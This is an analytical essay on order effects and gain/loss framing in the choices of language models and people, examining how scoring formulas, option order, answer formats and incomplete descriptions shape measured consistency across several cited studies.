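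The position judges favoured also depended on where the article appeared in the prompt. In seven of the eight rows, they more often favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last. A finding that a model "prefers the first option" may therefore apply only to one prompt layout.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better. This fits Buchanan and Foster's results on close choices. The pairs with reversed verdicts were hardly more alike in wording or structure than the others, but that doesn't rule out the explanation, because all the summaries were very similar and two texts can differ in wording while being almost equally good.

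If judges struggle to separate two options, it seems natural to let them answer "equal". An "equal" answer should stay the same when the options swap places. Zarei and colleagues sort each pair of verdicts into four classes:

| The two verdicts | Class | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| The same summary wins twice | Consistent preference | Yes |
| The same place wins twice | Strict reversal | No |
| "Equal" once and a winner once | Tie/preference disagreement | No |
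| "Equal" twice | Stable abstention | Yes |

Offering "equal" as an answer did not reliably make models more consistent on its own. With the article first, GPT-5 mini's strict reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but it answered "equal" in only one order for another 26.4% of pairs, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%. DeepSeek-V3.1's reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8% although it answered "equal" in just one of its 1,200 pairs with this layout, which suggests that adding an option can change a model's choices even if the model hardly ever picks it.

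The treatment of "equal" answers also affects choice probabilities. Suppose a model answers "equal" 8 times and takes the gamble twice in one order, then takes the gamble all 10 times in the other. If the experimenter discards the "equal" answers, the gamble's share is 100% in both orders and the model looks consistent. Counting each "equal" as half a choice gives 60% and 100%. Reporting "equal" as a separate answer shows that it fell from 8 answers to none.

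Refusing to choose can be a sensible way to say that two options are equal. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) described two job candidates with the same characteristics, listed in a different order, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined every time to choose between them. An experimenter who discarded these refusals as invalid would lose a consistent response.

### Questions with a right answer

Much of the evidence on order effects comes from exam questions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They put the right answer at A for every question, then at B, then C, then D, and measured accuracy each time. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the results don't separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter.

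The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's highest and lowest accuracy. None of the models used a thinking mode. The last column averages the gaps for Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Other languages, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
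| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that position matters less to larger models. The smallest model had the widest gaps, but the trend was uneven. When answering directly, Qwen3-235B had a wider gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a wider gap than DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding five example questions with short answers to the prompt widened Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points.

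Every model had a wider average gap outside English. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic, compared with 2.9 in English. The other languages had only 1,425 questions each, about a tenth of the English total, so chance could explain small differences such as DeepSeek-V4's, but it can't plausibly explain gaps of 20 points or more.

A model can have nearly the same accuracy in every order and still change many of its answers. For example, a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right in each of two orders could get 20 right only in the first order and another 20 right only in the second. It would then change 40 answers with no change in accuracy. Accuracy also stays the same when a model switches from one wrong answer to another.

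Such cancellation happens in practice. In the image tasks of Li, Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B changed 24.2% of its answers when the options changed order, but its accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a similar result on questions that included an "unknown" option. Using one fixed order instead of three rotations changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by 0.2 points, yet 7.8% of questions switched between "unknown" and a definite answer. Order consistency avoids this problem because it counts every changed answer, regardless of the direction of the change.

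Exam questions may also understate how much order affects preferences. A model that can solve an exam question is likely to choose the same answer wherever it appears, but its preference between two acceptable options can be weak enough for their order to determine its choice. Hard exam questions can also be close calls for a model, as Qwen3.8-27B's many changed answers suggest.

The direction of the effect can also vary between matters of taste. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two human names 82% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini chose the first of two fictional city names only 39% of the time. A model's habits on exam questions are therefore a poor guide to its choices between gambles. Of Ge and colleagues' three pairs of prospects, the first is probably the most likely to reveal an order effect,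 because its options are almost tied.

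## When is a loss version the same problem as a gain version?

"200 of 600 people will be saved" and "400 of 600 people will die" describe the same outcome, so a consistent chooser should keep the same option after this rewording. Putting the word "Lose" in front of $3,500 is a sign flip that leaves the chooser $3,500 poorer instead of $3,500 richer, so even a consistent chooser may have good reason to change options. Researchers often call both kinds of change "framing".

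Ge and colleagues create their loss versions by adding "Lose" to each option, which flips the signs of the outcomes. They nevertheless describe this in their paper as a change in the framing of "otherwise identical prospects", and they label it a framing effect in the slides.

### Separating outcomes from wording

Kühberger calls a change in preferences a reflection effect when it happens because the outcomes switch between real gains and real losses, and a framing effect when only the description differs. *All framing effects are not created equal* similarly distinguishes the domain of a problem (whether the chooser stands to win or lose) from its frame (whether the description presents the good or the bad side). The disease problem is in the loss domain under both wordings, since the best possible result is that nobody dies.

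Rewording a money problem takes a little more work. The usual method is to give the chooser some money first and then describe the options as losses from it. Applied to the $5,000 problem, the method gives four versions:

| | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooser can only end up richer** | An 80% chance of $5,000, or $3,500 for certain | You receive $5,000. Then take a 20% chance of losing all of it, or lose $1,500 for certain |
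| **Chooser can only end up poorer** | You pay $5,000. Then take a 20% chance of getting all of it back, or get $1,500 back for certain | An 80% chance of losing $5,000, or lose $3,500 for certain |

The two versions in each row are equivalent. In both versions in the top row, the sure option leaves the chooser $3,500 richer, and the gamble has an 80% chance of leaving them $5,000 richer. Ge and colleagues compare the top left version with the bottom right one, so the outcomes and the wording change together. If the answers differ, we can't tell which change caused it.

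In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choose between a sure 500 more and a 50% chance of 1,000 more, and 84% took the sure amount. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between a sure loss of 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000, and 69% gambled. Counting the initial amount, both groups were choosing between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

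Prospect theory links the reflection effect to the framing effect. Standard economic theory treats a $20 bet on a coin as a choice between current wealth and an even chance of $20 more or $20 less than that. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) call this unrealistic, because people think of small outcomes as gains and losses and not as levels of total wealth. In their theory, each further gain adds less value than the one before, and each further loss adds less pain. Kühberger quotes an estimate in which the value of a gain rises with the power 0.88 of its size, and the pain of a loss follows the same curve at a steeper slope. On that curve, saving 600 people is worth only 2.63 times as much as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 0.88 times as much as saving 200 for certain. Similarly, 600 deaths are 1.43 times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is 0.95 times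 as bad as 400 for certain. (This leaves out another part of the theory, in which people also give some probabilities too much weight and others too little.)

The curve alone predicts that people will be cautious over gains and gamble over losses, which is the reflection effect. If the wording can also change the starting point from which people count gains and losses, a framing effect follows.

### Two scoring rules and four choosers

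Ge and colleagues' formula suits a sign flip, because it rewards a choice that reverses:

sign-flip score = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

After a rewording, the choice should stay the same, so the matching formula compares the two choice probabilities directly:

rewording score = 1 − average of |p(gain) − p(loss)|

In both formulas, p is the choice probability of the same reference option, which is the gamble in these examples:

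| Chooser | Gambles in gain version | Gambles in loss version | Sign-flip score | Rewording score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, $5,000 problem | 100% | 0% | **1** | 0 |
| Risk-averse with $6,000, $5,000 problem | 0% | 0% | **0** | 1 |
| Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, 4,000 or 3,000 | 20% | 92% | **0.88** | 0.28 |
| Respondents to the disease problem | 28% | 78% | 0.94 | **0.50** |

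The scores in bold use the formula that fits the restatement. Only the risk-neutral chooser in the table both deserves and gets a perfect sign-flip score.

The risk-averse chooser is just as coherent. Suppose this person has $6,000 and values any level of wealth w at −1/w. This value rises with wealth, but more and more slowly, which produces the caution. The person works out the average value of each option and takes the highest, which is the one closest to zero:

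| Option | Possible wealth afterwards | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble, gain version | $11,000 (80%) or $6,000 (20%) | −0.0001061 |
| Sure gain | $9,500 | **−0.0001053** |
| Gamble, loss version | $1,000 (80%) or $6,000 (20%) | −0.0008333 |
| Sure loss | $2,500 | **−0.0004000** |

The person chooses the sure option both times. The choice over gains is close, since their certainty equivalent for the gamble is about $3,429. The choice over losses is easy, because the gamble would probably leave them with only $1,000, and they would accept a certain loss of up to $4,800 to avoid it. They apply the same rule to both choices and get a sign-flip score of 0.

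The result depends on the person's bank balance. With exactly $7,000, they would be indifferent between the two options in the gain version. With $8,000, they would gamble in the gain version, still take the sure loss in the loss version, and score 1. A measure of consistency should not jump from 0 to 1 because someone has another $2,000.

This objection affects some of Ge and colleagues' problems more than others. The prizes in the other two pairs are $100 or less, which is small compared with $6,000, so the same person would be almost risk-neutral and would reverse both choices. That person's average score over the three pairs would be 0.67. Someone who dislikes risk even when the stakes are tiny could score lower. Language models have no savings and the prompts don't mention any, so there is no obvious level of wealth at which to judge how cautious their choices are.

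Kahneman and Tversky's respondents scored high because they showed a strong reflection effect, with preferences reversing in the opposite direction to the risk-neutral chooser's. This doesn't violate description invariance, because the gain and loss versions had different outcomes.

The gain and loss versions of the disease problem have the same outcomes, so the appropriate score is 0.50. Someone who used the sign-flip formula by mistake would get 0.94 and might conclude that people answer the problem almost perfectly consistently, although it is one of the best-known examples of inconsistency in psychology. The same mistake would give a score of 0 to a model that chose the sure programme every time, even though that model would satisfy invariance.

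### How order bias can look like a frame effect

A model that always picks the first option gets a sign-flip score of 0 if the gain and loss versions list the options in the same order, but it can score as high as 1 if the order differs.

If the experimenter pools the answers from the two orders before applying the formula, the model chooses the gamble 50% of the time in both versions, so the score is 1 − |0.5 − (1 − 0.5)| = 1. The score is also 1 if the gamble comes first in the gain version and second in the loss version, because the model then appears to reverse its preference.

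| Chooser | Orders scored separately | Orders pooled first |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first option | 0 | 1 |
| Always takes the gamble | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the higher expected value | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 1 | 1 |

Scoring each option order separately gives the same result for a model that picks by position and a model that ignores whether it is winning or losing money. Pooling the orders gives these two models different scores, but it gives the model that picks by position the same score as a risk-neutral model.

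Ge and colleagues' formula averages over "contexts", which include the order of the prospects. They therefore probably scored each order separately, which lets order bias lower the frame score.

A weaker order bias does the same thing on a smaller scale. Suppose a model leans towards the higher expected value but also towards the first option:

| | Gamble first | Gamble second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
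| Gambles in gain version | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Gambles in loss version | 40% | 0% | 20% |

On average, this model's preference reverses exactly as a risk-neutral chooser's should, from gambling 80% of the time to 20%. But its sign-flip score is 0.6 whether the gamble comes first (1 − |1.0 − 0.6|) or second (1 − |0.6 − 1.0|), and its order consistency is also 0.6. The two scores match whenever the average preference reverses exactly and position has an equal effect on the gain and loss versions. A reader who saw both scores would naturally think the model had separate order and frame problems, when its only problem is sensitivity to position.

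The rewording score has the opposite weakness. If the order stays fixed, a model that always picks the first option gets a perfect rewording score because its choice doesn't change. Strong order bias can therefore hide a wording effect. Publishing all four choice probabilities, as in the last table, would let readers see how much of a score comes from position.

### Why people may look steadier than conversational models

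Order bias could explain part of Ge and colleagues' surprising finding that the loss versions affected people less than they affected conversational models. Order strongly affected the conversational models' choices but not the human group's. If the researchers scored each order separately, order bias would have lowered the conversational models' frame scores and barely changed the human score. This is an inference from the formula, but the researchers could check it by pooling the orders in their existing answers and recalculating the scores.

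The human frame score may also be high because the group was indecisive, especially over losses. Ge and colleagues fitted their model of choice to the answers with explicit odds and estimated β for people at 96 for gains but only 0.01 for losses, which implies an almost even split over losses. The estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 189. If half of the participants gamble over losses, the sign-flip score becomes 1 − |p(gain) − 0.5|, which is at least 0.5. With 70% gambling over gains, the score is 0.8, even though the group has no preference over losses to reverse.

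Other results suggest that people weren't reversing their choices the way a risk-neutral chooser would. Their choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of economicus. When people saw histories of payoffs instead of explicit odds, they became more decisive and less consistent, with changes of at least 6%, as one would expect if evenly split choices had been keeping their scores high. None of the models showed this pattern.

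The frame scores don't show whether people are less consistent than conversational models. Comparing answers along one row of the four-version table would be more informative because it would hold the final outcomes fixed, so risk aversion would no longer count as inconsistency.

### Does "200 saved" mean exactly 200?

A rewording test is fair only if the two wordings describe the same outcome. Mandel doubted that they do in the disease problem, because people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die".

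In one experiment, Mandel found the usual framing effect among people who read the numbers as minimums and no effect among those who read them as exact. This supports his explanation, though people who read numbers precisely may also differ in other ways, such as how carefully they compare the options. Adding "exactly" to the problem is a more direct test, and the results have mostly contradicted his explanation. They include the larger repeat of his experiment and results that Joe and Leif report from a colleague, who uses "exactly" in the version he gives to his classes. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

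The classic problem also describes the sure option incompletely, leaving out the deaths in the gain version and the survivors in the loss version. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, set out every combination of descriptions. Each of the two options can be described by its good side, its bad side or both, which makes nine versions in gain wording and nine in loss wording, and 81 ways to compare a gain version with a loss version.

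DeKay then repeated the experiment with 1,697 US adults who resembled the national population in most respects, apart from having more education. Each person saw four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, all in the same wording. The earlier experiment had always listed the sure option first, so this time DeKay randomised the order. The table shows how often people gambled in four of the comparisons, with the disease numbers as an illustration:

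| What the descriptions mention | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic version: half of the sure option, all of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% | +23.7 points |
| Everything about both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | +9.9 points |
| "200 saved" or a 2/3 chance that none are saved; "400 die" or a 1/3 chance that none die | 11.3% | 82.3% | +71.0 points |
| "400 not saved" or a 1/3 chance that 600 are saved; "200 do not die" or a 2/3 chance that 600 die | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 points |

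An experimenter can triple or reverse the effect by choosing what to leave out. In the third row, the gain version shows the good side of the sure option and the bad side of the gamble, while the loss version shows the bad side of the sure option and the good side of the gamble. The fourth row swaps these descriptions between the two versions. These comparisons measure the effect of missing information more than the effect of gains and losses.

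When the descriptions were complete, more than half of the classic gap disappeared, but about ten points remained. The remaining effect was statistically significant in three of the four kinds of problem, and regardless of which option came first. Many earlier studies had found no effect with complete descriptions, but typically fewer than 100 people answered the complete versions, compared with 477 in DeKay's study. Mandel's objection can't easily explain the remaining effect, because a reader who knows that 200 people will be saved and the other 400 won't be can't read "200" as "at least 200".

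DeKay suggests that people find "400 people will not be saved" less bad than "no people will be saved". In his model, "200 people will be saved" counts as +1 and "no people will be saved" as −1, but he estimated only −0.23 for "400 people will not be saved". The model values a complete description of the sure option by averaging its good and bad sides, which gives about +0.39 in gain wording and, by the same method, −0.39 in loss wording. The corresponding values in the classic version are +1 and −1, so the model predicts that complete descriptions should leave 39% of the classic effect. The gaps in the table give 42%. He added this explanation after planning the study, but it also performed better than the other explanations he compared on data from the earlier experiment.

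Money problems are less open to Mandel's objection. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, find it implausible that people read a sure gain of $500 as "at least $500". This concession carries some weight because they are otherwise sympathetic to the view that framing effects can be reasonable. Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with starting sums of 1,000 and 2,000 is therefore probably stronger evidence of a wording effect than the disease problem, though it also relies on people remembering to count the starting sum.

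### What a choice of words can reveal

Two logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information. Sher and McKenzie argued in 2006 that people rarely choose their words at random. A doctor who says 85% of patients survive a treatment may be hinting that this is better than usual, while one who says 15% die may be hinting that it is worse, so a listener who takes the hint is using relevant evidence.

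McKenzie and Sher's research group has tested both halves of this argument. In one experiment, participants read about either an excellent or a poor research team and then described its record to a manager. Those who read about the excellent team were more likely to mention its successes. In another, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both were half full. When the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup", they were more likely to hand over the one that had started full.

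The best evidence that such hints cause framing effects comes from two basketball experiments by Leong and colleagues (2017). People rated a player more highly if they read that he "made 40% of shots" than if they read "missed 60% of shots". A second group guessed how well a typical player shoots, and those who saw "made" guessed lower. A third group read that the player made 40% and missed 60%, along with one of the second group's guesses. Their ratings showed a similar gap, although they had all read the same description of the player. People who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess what was typical, showed a much smaller effect.

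These experiments concern a single thing that has a good side and a bad side. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown the same for choices between a sure option and a gamble. Each version of the disease problem describes both programmes as gains or both as losses. So even if a speaker who talks about survivors is hinting at something good, it isn't clear why the hint should favour the sure programme over the gamble.

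The same reasoning could apply to language models, since they learn from text in which people chose their words for a reason. A model that rates a treatment higher after reading "85% survive" may have learned a real regularity in that text. For choices between gambles, an experimenter can weaken this argument by stating both halves of every outcome, as DeKay did, so that neither version mentions only the good or the bad side.

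### Is it always a mistake to switch?

McKenzie and colleagues also question description invariance itself. The usual argument for it is that one option must be better, so someone who picks different options under different wordings must be wrong at least once. This assumes that people can rank every pair of options, and many people can't. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure in mind. If so, they have no settled preference between the hat and $15, so neither choice is a mistake.

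An indifferent person would choose the hat as soon as it came with an extra dollar, but someone with no settled preference might still be unsure. For example, if you care two to three times as much about location as about size, a flat that scores 5 for location and 5 for size is clearly better than one that scores 4 and 6. But it is better than one that scores 4 and 7.5 only if you care more than 2.5 times as much about location, and you may never have decided whether you do.

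Conflicting values can leave a choice open in a similar way. The philosopher Bermúdez uses the example of Agamemnon, who could see killing his daughter Iphigenia as obeying the goddess Artemis or as murdering his child. He knows that both describe the same act, but each gives him a different reason to act. Bermúdez argues that a rational person should be able to look at a hard choice from both sides, and that it can be rational to value the same thing differently under different descriptions.

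Kühberger doubts that Bermúdez's argument works for simple numerical descriptions. If one person says a project has a 70% chance of success and another says it has a 30% chance of failure, the second description doesn't seem to add a reason for or against the project. Bermúdez applies his argument to self-control, fairness and cooperation, not to simple choices between gambles. The descriptions in his examples raise different moral considerations, and describing an outcome as an $80 loss from a $100 gift doesn't obviously do that.

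Another test is to ask people who switch answers between versions whether they should have. Kahneman and Tversky reported, without giving figures, that people who noticed their conflicting answers to the disease problem were puzzled and still wished to be consistent. In two experiments by Frisch in 1993, 69% and 47% of those who switched said afterwards that they should have treated the versions the same.

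McKenzie and colleagues gave participants a slightly altered disease problem in both wordings. Participants chose the sure programme 71% of the time in the gain version and 55% of the time in the loss version, and about 20% of them switched. Participants also rated how reasonable it was to answer the two versions differently, on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable). The average rating was 1.3 among those who had switched and 0.1 among everyone else. Reading arguments for and against consistency barely changed these ratings. The figures include only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, but they don't support the idea that everyone who switches regrets it.

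A pattern of choices can still cost money even if no single choice in it is wrong. Suppose someone faces these two problems on the same day:

- Take $490 for certain, or a 50% chance of $1,000.
- Lose $500 for certain, or take a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

Someone who is cautious over gains and gambles over losses will end up either $490 ahead or $510 behind, with equal chances. Someone who makes the opposite choices will end up either $500 ahead or $500 behind, which is $10 better in both cases. Kahneman and Tversky showed real respondents making the worse pair of choices. McKenzie and colleagues accept the result but doubt that such matched problems often arise outside a laboratory. That doubt is less reassuring when a model makes thousands of choices from one budget.

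The defence based on unsettled preferences is strongest when the options are close in value. The disease problem is an extreme case, because a risk-neutral chooser is indifferent between the programmes and can switch without making a mistake. The $5,000 problem gives a risk-neutral chooser a clear answer, so a switch is much harder to defend as a matter of taste. In the gain version, a model might calculate that the gamble is worth $4,000 and take it. If it then accepts a certain loss of $1,500 from a $5,000 gift to avoid a 20% chance of losing it all, it has turned down the same gamble for $3,500.

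## How much does gain or loss wording change model choices?

Restating a problem without changing its outcomes had almost no effect in some studies and reversed most choices in others. Much of the difference comes from which answers the model is allowed to give and whether it can calculate which option is better.

### Advice about success and failure

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to advise someone on a serious decision, such as starting a medical treatment or signing a legal settlement. In one of the 240 scenarios, the user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario appears with four different chances of success and in three versions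 (gain, loss and neutral), for a total of 2,880 prompts.

The models, run at temperature 0, had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Their recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, far more often than between repeated runs of one prompt. But it switched between yes and no in only 0.63% of comparisons.

| Change from gain version to loss version | Comparisons |
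|---|---|
| "Uncertain" becomes "no" | 1,301 |
| "Yes" becomes "uncertain" | 681 |
| "No" becomes "uncertain", or "uncertain" becomes "yes" | 129 |
| "Yes" and "no" trade places | 42 |

Loss wording nearly always made the advice less favourable. How stable the models look depends on which of these changes a researcher counts:

| What counts as a change | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| The advice reverses between yes and no | 0.6% |
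| The model starts or stops recommending the step | 11–13% |
| The model starts or stops advising against it | 20–22% |
| The answer changes in any way | 32.4% |

The middle rows are ranges because the published counts don't break down the 129. The third row matters most to a user who will go ahead unless the model objects, and the second row matters most to a user who will act only on a clear yes.

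The low reversal rate could rise if the models had to answer yes or no. Suppose a model's leaning towards an investment runs from 0 to 100, and it answers "yes" above 60, "no" below 40 and "uncertain" in between. If loss wording lowers the leaning by 15 points, the model never switches from yes to no, because the middle band is 20 points wide. If it could only answer yes or no, with the cutoff at 50, the same drop would reverse its advice whenever its leaning started between 50 and 65.

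The models also rated the risk of each step from 1 to 5. All seven gave higher ratings on average under loss wording:

| Model | Any change | Yes/no reversal | Rise in risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
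| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

The ranking is not firm. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 32.0% of its recommendations and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 14.1%.

The effect on the ratings was largest when success was unlikely:

| Chance of success | Rise in risk rating | Rise in confidence rating |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.79 |
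| 40% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.11 | −0.14 |

The models may be reacting partly to the size of the number in the prompt. This would explain why loss wording raised their confidence most when it stated an 80% chance of failure, equivalent to a 20% chance of success, and lowered it slightly when it stated a 20% chance of failure. Three people rated 140 pairs of replies without knowing which wording had produced each reply. They found that replies to loss wording presented more risk and gave firmer guidance, but were not clearly more certain. A model's confidence rating can therefore change without much change in how confident its text sounds.

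Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a user who mentions the chance of failure could be hinting at doubts. This defence is stronger here than for a choice between gambles, because the user writes in the first person and asks, "What should I do?" Each version also gives only the chance of success or the chance of failure, and most of the changes disappeared when the prompt gave both.

### A sure option or a gamble

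Chandramouli and Gernand made models choose between two options, with no "uncertain" answer. The scenarios were a disease outbreak threatening 600 people, a reserve fund of $600,000, a storm threatening 600 units of city equipment, and a wildfire threatening 600 hectares of forest. The safe option saves a third of what is at stake. The gamble saves everything or nothing, with a one-in-three chance of success in the outbreak and the storm, and an unknown chance between 10% and 50% for the reserve fund and the wildfire. Six models made 11,519 choices, answering with a single letter and no thinking step.

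In the original scenarios, the outbreak and the fund had gain wording, while the storm and the wildfire had loss wording. A model that ignored wording but always chose the safe option for people and money, and always chose the gamble for equipment and forest, would choose the safe option in every gain prompt and never in a loss prompt. It would therefore seem to have the largest possible framing effect. To avoid this problem, the researchers wrote a mirrored version of each scenario, for example changing "200 people are saved for certain" to "400 people will die for certain". With every topic in both wordings, the same model would choose the safe option half the time under each, and the gap would be zero.

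The 198 students in the study saw only the original scenarios, so the topic could explain some or all of the differences in their choices. The models saw both sets:

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with 2 cards | Gap with 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
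| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

The first three columns of figures are for models given no extra information. All six models gambled more under loss wording, as people usually do. Their rewording scores can be at most 0.21 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the average size of the gaps within topics can't be smaller than the overall gap.

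The prompts describe only one side of the safe option, as the classic disease problem does. DeKay's results suggest that complete descriptions would shrink the gaps, at least in people. The size of each model's gap also depended on the exact wording, varying by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, across the original scenarios and two paraphrases.

The table uses the researchers' balanced comparison, which gives every topic equal weight under both wordings. They had planned to use a pooled comparison that included the paraphrases. Only the original scenarios had paraphrases, so they counted three times as much as the mirrored ones, and differences between topics were again partly mixed with the effect of wording. In the pooled comparison, the imaginary model that ignores wording would have a gap of 50 points (75% safe choices against 25%).

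GPT-4.1's result depends on how the scenarios are weighted. With two cards, its gap was about zero in the original scenarios and 22 points in the mirrored ones. Weighting the two sets equally gives a gap of 11 points, while weighting the originals three to one gives 5, which meets the researchers' standard for a small gap. Almost all of the 22 points came from the outbreak scenario described in terms of deaths. The model may have reacted to the mention of deaths or recognised a famous problem, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

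### Did more information reduce the effect?

The model chose which of seven cards to read, up to two, three or four. Each card gave one line about each option, on a subject such as cost, timing or the worst case. Most gaps shrank, but this could have several causes other than a weaker response to wording.

Adding cards changed the format of the task. Without them, a model answered immediately, whereas with them it first had to choose what to read and then answer in a second step. The cards also restated the outcomes. The "Benefits" card listed what each option would save and the "Worst case" card listed what it would lose, so a model that opened both saw gain and loss wording together.

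Most of the new details, such as delays and unknown side effects, also counted against the gamble. Such details can close the gap in choices between gain and loss wording even if wording matters as much as before. Suppose loss wording always takes 4 points off a model's internal score for the safe option. Without cards, the safe option leads by 3 points under gain wording and trails by 1 under loss wording, so the model chooses it 95% and 27% of the time. If the cards add 5 points to the safe option's score, it leads by 8 and 4 points, and the model chooses it more than 99% and 98% of the time. The gap in choices falls from 68 percentage points to 2, although wording still changes the score by 4 points.

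Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much like this. Loss wording cut its odds of a safe choice to about an eighth, both with no cards and with four, even though the gap in percentage points fell from 27 to 7. GPT-4o mini's gap nearly doubled between two cards and four, with no change in format. Cards that favoured neither option would give a fairer test of whether information helps.

### When probabilities move but choices don't

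Jev is a decision model from the company TypeSafe AI, designed for software that needs fast judgements. It takes a description of a situation and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option rather than writing text. It selects the option with the highest probability.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on the classic disease problem and an edited version of it. The study used gain and loss wordings and both option orders, with 250 runs of each combination.

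| Problem | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Change in the gamble's probability under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 100% | 97% | +34 points |
| Edited | 100% | 100% | −11 points |

The published confidence figures imply that the probability Jev gave to the gamble in the classic problem rose from about 5% to about 40%. Both are below 50%, so Jev nearly always selected the safe option. Its rewording score is 0.97 when calculated from its choices and 0.66 when calculated from its probabilities.

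The probabilities matter when software acts on them. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the probability is at least 80% and otherwise passes it to a person. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though the preferred option stays the same. The study has only one scenario of each kind, and loss wording had opposite effects in the two, so it doesn't show that loss wording generally moves Jev towards gambling.

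Temperature creates a similar difference between choices and probabilities in language models. Suppose a restatement raises the probability of the answer "A" from 45% to 55%. At temperature 1, this produces a 10-point gap in choices. At temperature 0.1, the probabilities become about 12% and 88%, a gap of 76 points, and at temperature 0 the model always switches to "A". A much larger shift, from 5% to 40%, does not change the answer at temperature 0. Chandramouli and Gernand used temperature 1 and Zhang and colleagues used temperature 0, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable.

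### Stories that change more than the wording

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models a choice between half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two points, which all have the same expected value. Each story had a gain version and a loss version. Payne scored the three choices 0, 1 and 2 in order of increasing risk. A positive effect means that a model took more risk in the loss version.

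| Story | Average effect | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Sports championship | +1.67 | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.43 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.32 | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.19 | −0.16 to +0.45 |
| Business merger | −0.03 | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Trade route | −0.04 | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Career change | −0.51 | −0.60 to −0.37 |

In these figures, the two military confrontations in English moved all five models towards risk, while the civilian stories had mixed effects. The championship had by far the largest effect, so the figures do not fully support Payne's claim that framing effects are much larger in military scenarios than in civilian ones.

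The championship versions aren't equivalent, however, because the game is tied in the gain version, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach may sensibly take more risks when caution means certain defeat, and GPT-4o mentioned the deficit when it explained its gamble. The military stories change less between versions, describing the same occupation of disputed land as either a threat or an opportunity. They are therefore better evidence that wording affects choices, although the loss version adds that the land rightfully belongs to the model's side.

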